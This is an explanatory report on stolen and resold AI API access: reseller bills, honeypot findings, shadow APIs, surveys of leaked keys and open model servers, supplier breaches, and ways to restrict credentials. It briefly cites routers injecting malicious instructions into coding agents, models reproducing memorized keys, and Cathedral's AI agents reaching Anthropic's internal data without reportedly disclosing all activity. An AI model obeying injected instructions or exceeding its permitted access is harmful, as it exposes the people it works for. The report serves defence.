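In one case Google described, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) links these requests to the bill of almost $1 million that Jet Night left one victim. The bill was larger than the total thieves spent with the keys of all Railway's customers.

If the whole bill built up in those eight hours, it averaged about $2 a request and $125,000 an hour, at 17 requests a second. A subscriber's $60 would have covered 30 requests, so nobody paying the official price could have sold such a subscription.

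Two dollars is a lot for one request. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, one of the most expensive models, it buys 80,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of a short novel. A coding agent can use that many in one request because it resends the whole session at every step, but a short question and answer would cost a few cents. Unit 42's figures for resellers in general are tens of millions of requests a day for hundreds of thousands of dollars, which works out to at most ten cents a request.

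So Jet Night's subscribers may have been running long agent sessions on the most expensive models, or part of the bill may have built up outside the eight hours. Sugue doesn't connect the two figures. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google on "cumulative charges" that reached $1 million at some organizations before they revoked the access, which is also consistent with a longer period. If the bill built up over 24 hours, the rate was about $42,000 an hour, and every time in the calculation below would be three times as long.

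At either rate, the loss follows from a simple product:

loss ≈ cost per hour × hours until someone stops the spending

Once the theft has begun, the victim has little influence over the hourly cost, which depends on how many subscribers the reseller sends through the key and which models they choose, but can do much more to limit how long the theft lasts. The duration matters even though losses grow more slowly than reported in some headlines. TechRadar wrote that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but at $125,000 an hour, six minutes cost $12,500 and reaching $100,000 takes 48 minutes.

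### Why an alert is weaker than a cap

With a hard cap, the provider or cloud host refuses further requests once an account has spent a set amount. At $125,000 an hour, an account reaches a $5,000 cap in about two and a half minutes. An alert set at $5,000 goes off at the same moment, but the requests continue until a person reads it, decides it is genuine and revokes the key.

| What the company has set up | When the spending stops | Loss |
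|---|---|---|
| A hard cap of $5,000 | After 2.4 minutes | $5,000 |
| An alert at $5,000, and someone acts on it within half an hour | After 32 minutes | About $67,500 |
| An alert at $5,000 that goes off at 2 am, and someone acts on it at 8 am | After 6 hours | About $755,000 |
| Neither | After 8 hours | $1 million |

How much the alert helps therefore depends on who is awake to read it. This matters less for most other kinds of theft from a cloud account. Thieves who mine cryptocurrency on a victim's machines, for example, usually run up the bill gradually, so an alert read the next morning may still prevent most of the loss.

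A cap has weaknesses too. It takes effect only after the host has counted the usage, so if the count runs ten minutes late, the thief can spend about another $21,000. It also has to cover the whole account, because a separate limit on each key would not have stopped the attacker who kept making new accounts. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a privileged developer's account can lift billing limits and switch off usage alerts, so the login that can change the cap should not be one that developers use every day.

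Companies hesitate to set hard caps mainly because a cap also stops the real application. If an insurer normally spends $4,000 a day on its chatbot, a cap of $5,000 a day could shut the chatbot down after a hailstorm, when customers need it most. The insurer could set the cap at $15,000 and an alert at $6,000, which would give staff some time to check whether the extra traffic came from customers. At Jet Night's rate, staff would have had only about four minutes between the alert and the cap, but the cap would still have limited the loss to $15,000. For most companies, a few hours without a chatbot would do much less harm than a $755,000 bill, especially since Unit 42 finds that victims have little chance of getting such money back.

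Spending caps alone would not end the trade. A reseller could still take $1 million worth of use from 200 companies with caps of $5,000 each, but it would need 200 working keys instead of one and would have to keep replacing them.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some resellers look for servers that don't require a key. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security company Pillar ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a badly protected system and records what visitors try to do with it. Pillar's imitated AI servers that a company had mistakenly left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that it recorded 35,000 attack sessions.

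Cohen and Fogel traced some of these to silver.inc, a marketplace that advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. It offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the official price. They describe a supply chain in which one party scans the internet for open servers, another checks what the servers can do, and the marketplace sells the access. The evidence linking the checks to the marketplace is fairly direct, because the checks came from silver.inc's own network. The link to the scanning is inferred from timing, because silver.inc's checks followed public scans by two to eight hours on average. The same delay could occur if the marketplace were using publicly available scan results.

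The figure of 35,000 counts sessions, not victims. Every session took place on the decoy, so none of them cost a real company anything, and one automated scanner can account for thousands. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into companies' files and databases, and Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between it and silver.inc. They also report an average of 972 sessions a day over 40 days, which would make almost 39,000 sessions rather than 35,000.

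A honeypot can show that people are looking for open servers and what they try first, but not how many real servers they got into, what the owners lost or how many customers silver.inc had. It also attracts only people looking for unprotected machines. A thief who already has a working key to Amazon Bedrock has no reason to look for one, so Pillar's data can't show how common the Jet Night kind of theft is.

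The data also doesn't show how silver.inc could offer models from so many providers. Open servers often run free models that their owners downloaded, and breaking into one of those doesn't give access to GPT or Claude. Some open servers may have been gateways with keys to commercial models. Otherwise, silver.inc must have had other sources, or its customers weren't getting the models they had paid for.

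### What the buyers get

Selling one model under another's name seems to be common in this market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that offer well-known models through an undisclosed route, including in countries where the provider doesn't sell. They examined 92 research projects that used language models through an API, all from two leading AI conferences, and found that 21 had used at least one shadow API. They then traced those services through other public code, which led them to 17 shadow APIs and 187 academic papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

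Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services. They sent set questions to 24 of the models on offer and compared the answers with those of known models. This method had been right 96% of the time on models whose identity they knew. Eleven of the 24 did not match the advertised model. The models that two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model from the GLM-4 family. On questions from a medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the three services.

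One mismatch favored the buyer, because the service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, which is more capable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three services can't represent all 17. They also did not establish where the sellers got their access. The providers' terms forbid resale, but a seller might be using discounted credit or accounts opened under false names rather than stolen keys.

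Buyers can't easily check the bill either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays that pass requests on to several providers, found that five of them reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to every request. The relay may have invented the extra tokens or added hidden text to the request, and the buyer can't tell which from the invoice.

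The greater danger to a buyer's employer is that the reseller can read everything that passes through. A coding session often contains passwords and keys, as Cursor's stolen traces did. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such intermediaries, in which 18 (about 4%) abused credentials that passed through them and nine (about 2%) inserted malicious instructions for the user's coding agent. Those shares are small, and the study covered intermediaries in general, not only sellers of stolen access. Still, a developer who buys cheap access to save her company money may be giving the reseller the company's own keys to add to its pool.

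### What the provider sees

If a Jet Night subscriber uses a stolen key to ask for help with a fraud, the provider's records attribute the request to the key's owner. If the key is for Bedrock, Anthropic has no record of the request.

Providers usually respond to serious abuse by closing the account. When the key is stolen, this stops the victim's application, while the subscriber's next request goes out with another company's key. The model's safeguards still apply, so it may refuse a harmful request, but the subscriber can keep rewording the request without risking an account of her own.

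Resellers also pool accounts that they have opened themselves under false names. Anthropic described these accounts in February 2026, after finding that Chinese AI developers had used resellers to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". Each network may have fewer stolen accounts than fraudulent ones, but the stolen ones are harder for Anthropic to deal with because closing them can hurt real customers.

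Those developers needed resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, a restriction it attributes to national security concerns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The resellers spread the requests over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single company saw all of them. If the key is stolen, a provider that checks where the customer is based will find a real business in a permitted country. Thieves were already using stolen keys this way in 2024, when CyberInsider reported on a Russian who used stolen Amazon credentials to reach Claude.

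Most people who buy resold access are probably not criminals or rival AI companies. Unit 42 describes many as developers looking for a low price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes an informal economy that serves developers in mainland China, with separate businesses for opening accounts, passing phone checks and reselling unused quotas. These buyers' ordinary requests are mixed with harmful ones, and PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that such a mixture makes misuse difficult to detect and block.

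The mixture could also reveal the theft, though more easily to the victim than to the provider. The airline knows that its help chat answers questions about luggage, mostly in English. If the account suddenly starts getting 17 requests a second, in Korean, to write software, the airline has good reason to suspect theft. The provider may see only a customer whose business is growing, unless the airline has told it what to expect.

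### Resold access and cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed attackers' lower costs to widely available automated hacking tools, which they combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These tools work through a target exhaustively and may call a model thousands of times, so the price per request matters to attackers.

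John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, similarly told Sugue that attackers gain scale partly "by stealing tokens from unwitting third parties", and that companies that secure their AI accounts also protect others from cheap automated attacks. Google sells security services, but his argument doesn't depend on that. A company that decides it can afford an occasional fraudulent bill is overlooking the attacks that buyers can carry out on others with the stolen access.

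Neither the NCSC nor Google has published how many attacks used resold access. The NCSC also mentions open models, which attackers can run without a reseller, a stolen key or any provider's permission. Closing every shop like Jet Night would therefore make some attacks more expensive, but it wouldn't affect those that use open models.

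## Surveys of apps, code and servers that give away model access

The thefts behind Jet Night came to light because somebody received a huge bill. Most of the mistakes that allow such thefts never make the news, so reported cases don't show how common they are. Several research groups have tried to measure this by searching public code, web pages and servers.

### Free chat windows used as APIs

The newest of these surveys, *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), deals with free use rather than stolen keys. It examines software that turns the free use a company offers on its website or in its app into an API for other programs. One such project, Chipotlai Max, uses the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot to write code. Visitors pay nothing for such a chatbot, but if the company rents the model from a provider, it pays for every answer, including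 the code.

This is possible because a chat window has to send each question to the company's server, and another program can copy that request. The server may check that the request belongs to a valid session and that the account has free use left, but a request from a stranger's coding tool can pass both checks. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes from such software to a model, and 83% of them copied the product's requests this way. The rest controlled a web browser or the company's own app.

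Companies also tend to count free use by account. On 304 of the routes (19%), the software could choose among several accounts, so it could switch to another when one account's allowance ran out.

The researchers searched GitHub with 24 queries and examined 5,032 repositories to find the projects. They had OpenAI's coding agent trace where each candidate program sent its users' requests, then manually reviewed every project that seemed to qualify. This search and an earlier manual one found 513 projects that drew on 64 services. DeepSeek's website was the most common source, used by 105 projects, followed by the Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT websites. The services also included coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

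The study can't show what share of chat products can be exploited this way, because the researchers started from software that already exploited them. They also left out paid subscriptions and developer APIs, so the figures don't cover the kind of theft that supplied Jet Night. Their evidence comes from code and the services' documentation, which show how a project is built to work but not whether it worked on a given day. They probably missed some projects. When they rechecked 100 rejected repositories, two qualified. If the same share held for all roughly 4,500 rejected repositories, they missed about 90.

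Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026, so the practice is growing quickly. Most projects have hardly any following. The median project had one star (a GitHub user's bookmark), while the top ten had 89% of all stars. Exploiting free access on a large scale can still be profitable. Hou and colleagues cite the coding tool Kilo Code, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits and then resold the access. They also cite the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Stripe sells fraud detection, so that figure deserves some caution.

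Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. The researchers reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the providers of all 64 services, but don't report any replies. GitHub had already put a warning about malicious content on two of the projects.

### Keys in web pages

A developer who puts a key into a web page gives it to every visitor, because the browser has to download the page's code. In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched for such keys on the home pages of about 10 million websites, using copies from September 2025. Of the 14 services whose keys they checked, only OpenAI mainly sells access to models.

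They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys and sent each to OpenAI with a harmless request. OpenAI accepted 181 of them. The working keys were on 256 websites, at least one of which was among the 5,000 most popular. The test confirms that the keys were live, but not that they could call an expensive model or that the accounts had any money left.

The 256 sites are about one in 36,000 of those searched, but most websites don't use OpenAI's models. The share of sites using the models that expose a key would be more useful, but nobody knows how many sites use them. The share would be about 0.5% if there were 50,000 in the sample, and about 5% if there were 5,000.

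The true number of exposed keys is probably higher than 181. The researchers searched only home pages, and their scanner can miss a key that a page assembles from pieces. They also found 283 working AWS keys but did not test whether any gave access to the models on Bedrock. Some might, since the thieves in several of Mandiant's cases used ordinary cloud credentials to switch on model services.

Across all 14 services, 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in the visitor's browser, and most of those were in bundles, which are files that a build tool assembles from many smaller ones. Many of the developers may have thought they were following the usual advice to keep keys in environment variables. But a badly configured build tool can copy the key from the variable into the bundle, and a search of the source code will find only the variable's name.

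Other exposures came from outside suppliers. About 24% of the OpenAI keys were in files that websites loaded from another company's servers, the highest share of any service. If a supplier leaves its own key in a script, every website that uses the script exposes the key. One credential in a script from the domain likr.tw accounted for 3,752 cases, so the number of affected websites can be far higher than the number of keys.

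The researchers emailed the owners, and the number of exposed OpenAI keys they were tracking fell from 153 to 44 within two weeks. But a key deleted from a page can remain in cached or archived copies. Across all the services, owners had removed about half the exposed credentials after two weeks and revoked only about a quarter. Almost six months after the emails, 660 of the 1,175 credentials that had worked at the start still worked.

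### Keys in public code and in a model's memory

Kenney and colleagues note that Meli and colleagues had already found secrets on a large scale in public GitHub repositories in 2019, and that many stayed valid long after their owners had published them. Secrets can now also leak through AI agents' skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task and often contain code. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP, searched the code for secrets, and ran skills with fake credentials in a closed-off environment.

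Debugging messages caused 73.5% of the weaknesses found. A programmer may have a skill print its settings, including a key, to see why it failed. This does little harm on her own screen, but in an agent's session the key can end up in a stored trace like the ones Cursor lost.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the leaked credentials "immediately exploitable". The phrase seems to describe how easily an attacker could get a credential. Tests with fake credentials can't show whether a real one still works, and the figure covers all kinds of credentials, not just keys to models.

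Developers also train language models on public code, and the models can memorize parts of it. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents six provider keys that three models reproduced. Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and a Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two keys. The researchers found all six on GitHub, so the models had not invented them. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether any key worked.

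Six examples show that models can repeat memorized keys, but not how often they do. The paper's larger counts come from small models that the researchers deliberately trained on keys. A thief could also have found all six keys by searching GitHub. Memorization matters more when the owner has deleted a key from GitHub, because she can't delete it from the model, though she can still revoke it. The keys that models repeat may also be older and less valuable than average, since models more readily memorize strings that appear many times in their training data. One example is a key from a popular tutorial, which its owner has probably disabled.

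### Servers open without a login

Some organizations run open models on their own servers, often with a tool called Ollama. By default, Ollama doesn't ask for a login, so if an organization connects its server to the internet without adding protection, strangers can use its models too.

For *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2026), Hou, Han and colleagues searched for such servers in April 2025 using FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. They found 320,102 services across 15 tools, including 155,423 running Ollama. They then sent requests to all the Ollama services without logging in. About 14.7% returned some information, such as their software version, but only about 300, or 0.19%, answered a request to write text.

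These figures are far below the ones first published. A preprint of the same survey, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), reported that 80% of a sample of 384 Ollama services had responded and 57% had answered requests for text. The final paper gives the same number of responses, 309, but from a sample of 877. It also discards more than half of them as uninformative standard replies, which may have come from default settings or from defences against scanners. That leaves 15%, so the preprint's 80% overstates the problem more than fivefold. The 15% is close to the result for all 155,423.

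In *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, a 2026 Web Conference paper, Liu, Hu and colleagues tested what an outsider could do. In August 2025 they took 71,249 entries for 16 tools from the same search engine. After they removed dead and duplicate entries, about 25,000 live servers remained. Of these, 54% responded to the researchers' probes, and 75% of the responding servers, or about 41% of the live servers, answered at least one request without a login. For most tools, the share that an outsider could get into was much smaller.

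| Tool | Live servers | Gave a valid answer without a login | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 1,811 | 421 (23%) | Tamper with the model on 417 (23%) |
| Dify | 6,136 | 5,062 (82%) | Enter the database on 217 (3.5%) with the default password |
| Open WebUI | 5,896 | 4,181 (71%) | Open the interface on 35 (0.6%) |
| SillyTavern | 4,181 | 210 (5%) | Open the interface on 34 (0.8%) |
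| AnythingLLM | 1,047 | 173 (17%) | Open the interface on 48 (4.6%) |

Dify and Open WebUI account for about nine-tenths of the servers behind the 75%. People use both through a web page, so a server has to send a visitor's browser some information before she logs in. Liu and colleagues counted a sign-in page that loaded normally as a successful answer. When they checked whether anyone could open the interface without logging in, they found no Dify servers that allowed it.

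The databases of 358 Dify servers were reachable from the internet, and 217 of them accepted the password printed in Dify's public source code. These databases hold user accounts, conversations and uploaded documents. The researchers reported the flaws they found to the tools' makers. After waiting without an adequate response, they had seven of the flaws entered in the public register of vulnerabilities.

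An open server can also expose an API key for a commercial model. Hou and colleagues warn that components that call Google's Gemini in ComfyUI, a tool for building image and text workflows, may leak their keys.

### From a count to a risk

Some of the open servers in a scan may be honeypots like Pillar's, which a survey could easily count as real servers. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. Over 84 days, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, mostly by automated programs checking what the servers were. Security teams also plant fake keys in code to catch thieves.

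Counts from security companies need particular care, because a company that sells scanning for leaked keys has a commercial reason to publish the number of strings its scanner flags rather than the number that work. Kenney and colleagues point out that such a count depends on what the scanner recognizes, whether it counts copies separately and whether anyone checks that the secrets still work. The scanner that Demir and colleagues used flagged about two million strings, but the services accepted only 1,748 of them. Most of the others were harmless identifiers that looked like GitHub tokens.

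A single study can also both overcount and undercount leaks. Demir and colleagues criticize a study by Truffle Security, the company behind that scanner, for not separating private keys from those that owners can safely publish. The study also searched stored copies of pages, which leave out anything the browser loads later, so it would have missed many real leaks.

Scans also miss systems they can't reach. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of devices at the edges of networks that use the newer system of internet addresses, found few exposed model tools but warns against concluding that they are rare elsewhere. A company's internal systems are even harder to survey. No public scan would have found the contractor's login in the Mythos case, the OAuth tokens at Context.ai or the credential that opened Railway's task scheduler. LiteLLM's master key is an exception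 because a search of public code might have found it before the attacker did.

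## Mixpanel and the Cathedral test: supplier access that did not reach the models

Most of the breaches described so far involved an outside company, and several ended with a stranger using somebody's models or reading their training data. But AI providers also buy ordinary services, such as visitor statistics and personnel software, and a break-in through one of those may not reach the models. OpenAI had such a case in 2025 and Anthropic had one in 2026.

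### What the attacker took from Mixpanel

Mixpanel sells web analytics, which show a company how visitors use its website. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, the site where developers manage their API accounts. According to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025), Mixpanel said its breach began with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers, so the attacker may not have been targeting OpenAI in particular.

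According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the exported data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user and organization IDs. The attacker got no chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, session tokens or payment details, so the stolen data couldn't be used to send requests to a model on a customer's account. OpenAI therefore didn't advise anyone to change a password or replace a key, unlike Braintrust or Vercel.

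Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November 2025. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI doesn't say when. OpenAI couldn't see whose details were in the affected dataset until Mixpanel shared it on 25 November, 16 days after learning of the intrusion. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

On 19 December, OpenAI corrected the notice, which had mentioned only API users. The breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had already notified these users along with everyone else.

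OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services during the investigation and stopped using it after reviewing the incident. OpenAI didn't name a particular failing and said only that it holds suppliers to a high standard of security and privacy. It also began wider reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Analytics is one of the easier services to give up, because a website works just as well without it.

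Leaving a supplier doesn't bring back the data, but OpenAI could have reduced the loss by sending the supplier less. An analytics company can count how many developers open a billing page by giving each visitor a random number. Names and email addresses make it convenient for staff to look up one customer, but they also made the file worth stealing.

### Twelve hours at Anthropic

Anthropic has a vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test its systems and rewards them for reporting flaws. Cathedral, a new cybersecurity company, took part using AI agents. The Washington Post reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings on 26 October 2026. According to Yildirim's (2026) summary of the draft in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents found ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12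 hours.

The agents got in through flaws in third-party business software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes it as ordinary software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Nobody has publicly named the software or the flaws, so other companies that use the same products can't tell from the reports whether they have the same problem. According to Cathedral, some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

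Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached what it called a "limited set" of its sales, HR and IT systems. The data included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or Claude users' conversations, and the published reports of Cathedral's draft do not contradict this.

The two companies disagree about how serious the result was and how much Cathedral disclosed. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated what the findings mean for national security. Yildirim reports that an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was more worried, because Chinese hackers might exploit similar flaws. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute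 minimum. Both claims could be true, since a team can access very little data and still not report everything it tried.

Cathedral and Anthropic also each have something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells AI-driven security for military use, and a quick break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government body that no longer exists, and one of them was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic would like its customers to think that little happened. As of 2 December, the posts listed on Anthropic's *Security* page included no account of the test, so outsiders have only the reports of an unpublished draft and what the companies told journalists.

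Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the researchers' access the same day. This is better than at Uber, where no alert fired when someone used Fireworks's credentials. But Anthropic's statement leaves unclear what the monitoring missed, and a real thief wouldn't have reported that activity. Even a same-day response may be too late to protect business data, because someone can copy a salary list in seconds.

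### What separated this data from the models

OpenAI had sent data to Mixpanel, and the attacker copied it from Mixpanel's systems. Nothing in OpenAI's notice suggests that Mixpanel had a login to OpenAI's own systems, whereas Fireworks had one to Uber's storage.

The separation was probably less complete than that suggests. Websites usually load an analytics company's code directly into their pages. If OpenAI did this, an attacker who could change Mixpanel's code might have read what developers saw or typed on the site, perhaps including new API keys. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems.

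Anthropic hasn't explained how it separates its sales and HR software from its models. Companies generally use separate accounts, networks and credentials. HR software usually runs in its maker's cloud, under an account that has no rights over the servers where the models run. Those servers are on a network that accepts connections from only a few approved machines, so someone who breaks into the HR software can't connect to them from there. A password or token for one system doesn't work on the other.

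Any of these can fail when someone takes a shortcut. An administrator may use one login for everything, or an engineer may paste a server key into a chat message. At Railway, the task scheduler accepted a credential meant only for finishing builds, which connected two systems that were supposed to be separate.

Model weights have some further protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced a security standard partly meant to prevent their theft. The standard included limits on network traffic leaving Anthropic's systems, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Such limits work because weights are large. If a model's files total one terabyte and the network lets out 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take almost 28 hours, which gives staff time to notice. The same limit would not protect HR data,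 because a five-megabyte salary list could be copied in half a second.

Anthropic has since added restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026). It also runs some of its testing on dedicated machines with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

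None of this proves that the separation would have stopped a determined thief. Cathedral's researchers didn't reach the weights, but they were working under a programme with rules, and Anthropic cut them off. They might have reached them with another week and no rules.

### How business data can lead to a key

The people in the Mixpanel file had accounts on the site where OpenAI's customers create API keys, so a thief who wanted keys could use the file to choose people to deceive.

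Suppose the developer at Tamarack Mutual gets an email that appears to come from OpenAI. It greets her by name, gives Tamarack's real organization ID, and warns that someone has misused her key. It says she must confirm the key on a linked page to keep the chatbot running. Few strangers would know the ID, even though it isn't secret like a password, so it makes the email more convincing. If she pastes in the key, the thief gains access to the models, which the Mixpanel file alone didn't provide.

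OpenAI warned customers about this kind of message. It said it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and it recommended a second login factor. That factor protects her account if she gives away her password, but not if she gives away an API key.

The data that Cathedral reached could help an attacker in more ways. Chat messages and meeting transcripts can contain the internal names of unreleased models, and such leaked details reportedly helped the Discord group find Mythos. Job titles and account records show which employees are administrators. Salaries and job offers could help someone choose an employee to bribe or to approach with a fake job. Access to IT systems is probably the most useful, because some can reset passwords or install software on staff laptops. The published reports don't indicate whether Cathedral's agents could do either.

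So an attacker who has business data usually still has to take at least one more step, which may fail. But that step can come months later, and the victim may never connect it to the original breach.

### Providers' own errors

Cathedral's test is the closest to a direct comparison, because the same researchers tried two ways into the same company. Anthropic said they spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software before they turned to the business software it had bought. This suggests the bought software was a much easier way in. However, the test involved only one team and one target, and the researchers may have learned things in the first few days that helped them later. The detail about the failed attempt also comes from Anthropic, which looks better if its own software withstood the attack.

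Providers have also exposed data when no supplier was involved. In July 2024, an engineer pointed out that the Mac version of ChatGPT stored conversations as plain text on users' computers, where an intruder could easily read them. OpenAI then encrypted them, according to Fortune (2024). Nearly two years later, Anthropic left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before announcing the model.

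Other breaches are harder to attribute to a supplier or to OpenAI itself. Fortune also reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. The hacker could have used an employee's password or a flaw in bought software, and only the flaw would count as a supplier failure. In September 2026, an "ethical hack" of OpenAI exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts through software flaws, but Yildirim doesn't say whose software had them.

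*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing incidents several AI companies disclosed between July and September 2026 involved an outside testing vendor they shared. Anthropic wrote that precautions by both itself and the vendor could have prevented its incidents.

| Case | Outside company's part | Provider's part | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
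| Mixpanel | Let an attacker export data | Sent names and email addresses to an analytics supplier | Contact details of API customers |
| Cathedral test | Made software with flaws | Not published | Sales, HR and IT data |
| Mythos Preview | Contractor reportedly shared access | Probably gave the contractor's login too much access | Use of a restricted model |
| ChatGPT for Mac | None reported | Stored chats unencrypted | Chats on users' own computers |
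| OpenAI's messaging systems | Not published | Not published | Details of its technology |

Only the Mac app case is clearly one side's fault. In the Mixpanel and Mythos cases, an outside company let someone in, and the provider had influenced how much that person could reach. A count of "third-party breaches" would include both cases and hide the provider's share of the responsibility.

The public evidence is not enough to show which source of risk is larger. A fair comparison would need the number of suppliers and the access each one has, as well as the number of breaches. Ten suppliers breached in a year would be 2% of the total if a provider had 500 suppliers, but 50% if it had 20. The comparison would also have to weigh the damage, since 100 stolen contact lists may matter less than one stolen copy of a model's weights.

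Suppliers' failures also become public more often than providers' own. A supplier such as Mixpanel has thousands of customers, any of which may publish what happened, while a provider that discovers its own mistake can sometimes fix it quietly. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 about the break-in at its messaging systems, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. This difference in disclosure probably makes suppliers look worse than they are. But suppliers keep quiet too. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the testing vendor declined in August to say whether the same problem had affected other clients.

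Anthropic's figure of more than 18,000 fixed security issues shows that a provider can have many faults in its own systems, but it doesn't fill the gap. An issue might be anything from a missing update to an open database, and the total doesn't show how many anyone had exploited.

Mandatory reporting would help somewhat. Anthropic has proposed that AI developers report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur. But that rule would probably not cover a stolen contact list. A government could also compare the two sources of risk only if the reports recorded how each intruder got in and whose setting had allowed it.

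## Limiting what a leaked credential can do

Tamarack Mutual, the fictional insurer, left its chatbot's key with default permissions and no expiration date, and at least 43 people could use copies of it. Tamarack can't prevent every leak, but it can make sure a leaked key lets someone do much less. The first steps mostly change settings on the key or the account. The later ones replace the key with a credential that expires within minutes or doesn't work on another machine.

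### Fewer models and functions

The chatbot needs one cheap model, so Tamarack first restricts the key to that model and to the functions the chatbot calls. A thief could then do little with the key except run up the bill. The restriction causes almost no trouble until the chatbot changes. If the developer switches it to a newer model and forgets to update the list of allowed models, every request fails until someone works out why.

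At Anthropic, the main boundary is the workspace. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, uploaded files belong to one workspace, so a key limited to the chatbot's workspace can't open files in another. Admin keys are harder to restrict. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* warns that every admin key from its developer console has full access to all functions that accept admin keys, so a program that only reads usage reports shouldn't hold one.

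Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 Google keys, left in public web pages, that could call Gemini because nobody had restricted them. Developers had made the keys for services like Google Maps, and the keys gained access to Gemini when someone turned on its API in the same project. In their own posts, one affected developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, and another reported $1 million.

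Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard Google key identifies the project to bill but not the caller, so Google can't check whether the caller has permission. On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini. Each of its new "auth keys" acts as a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, and works only with Gemini by default. Google planned to reject all standard keys from September. The change caused some trouble for customers, and in a forum thread, *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, Google's staff asked developers to report software that couldn't handle the new keys.

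### Only from known networks and machines

A thief who copies a key from a log will usually try it from a different network address. An IP allowlist blocks this by having the provider accept the key only from addresses the customer has listed. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, customers can list up to 50 addresses or ranges, and Google offers a similar restriction. Anthropic recommends an allowlist in *Authentication*, its guide to credentials, but its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* says the feature is available only on Enterprise plans and asks customers to send their addresses to Anthropic's staff.

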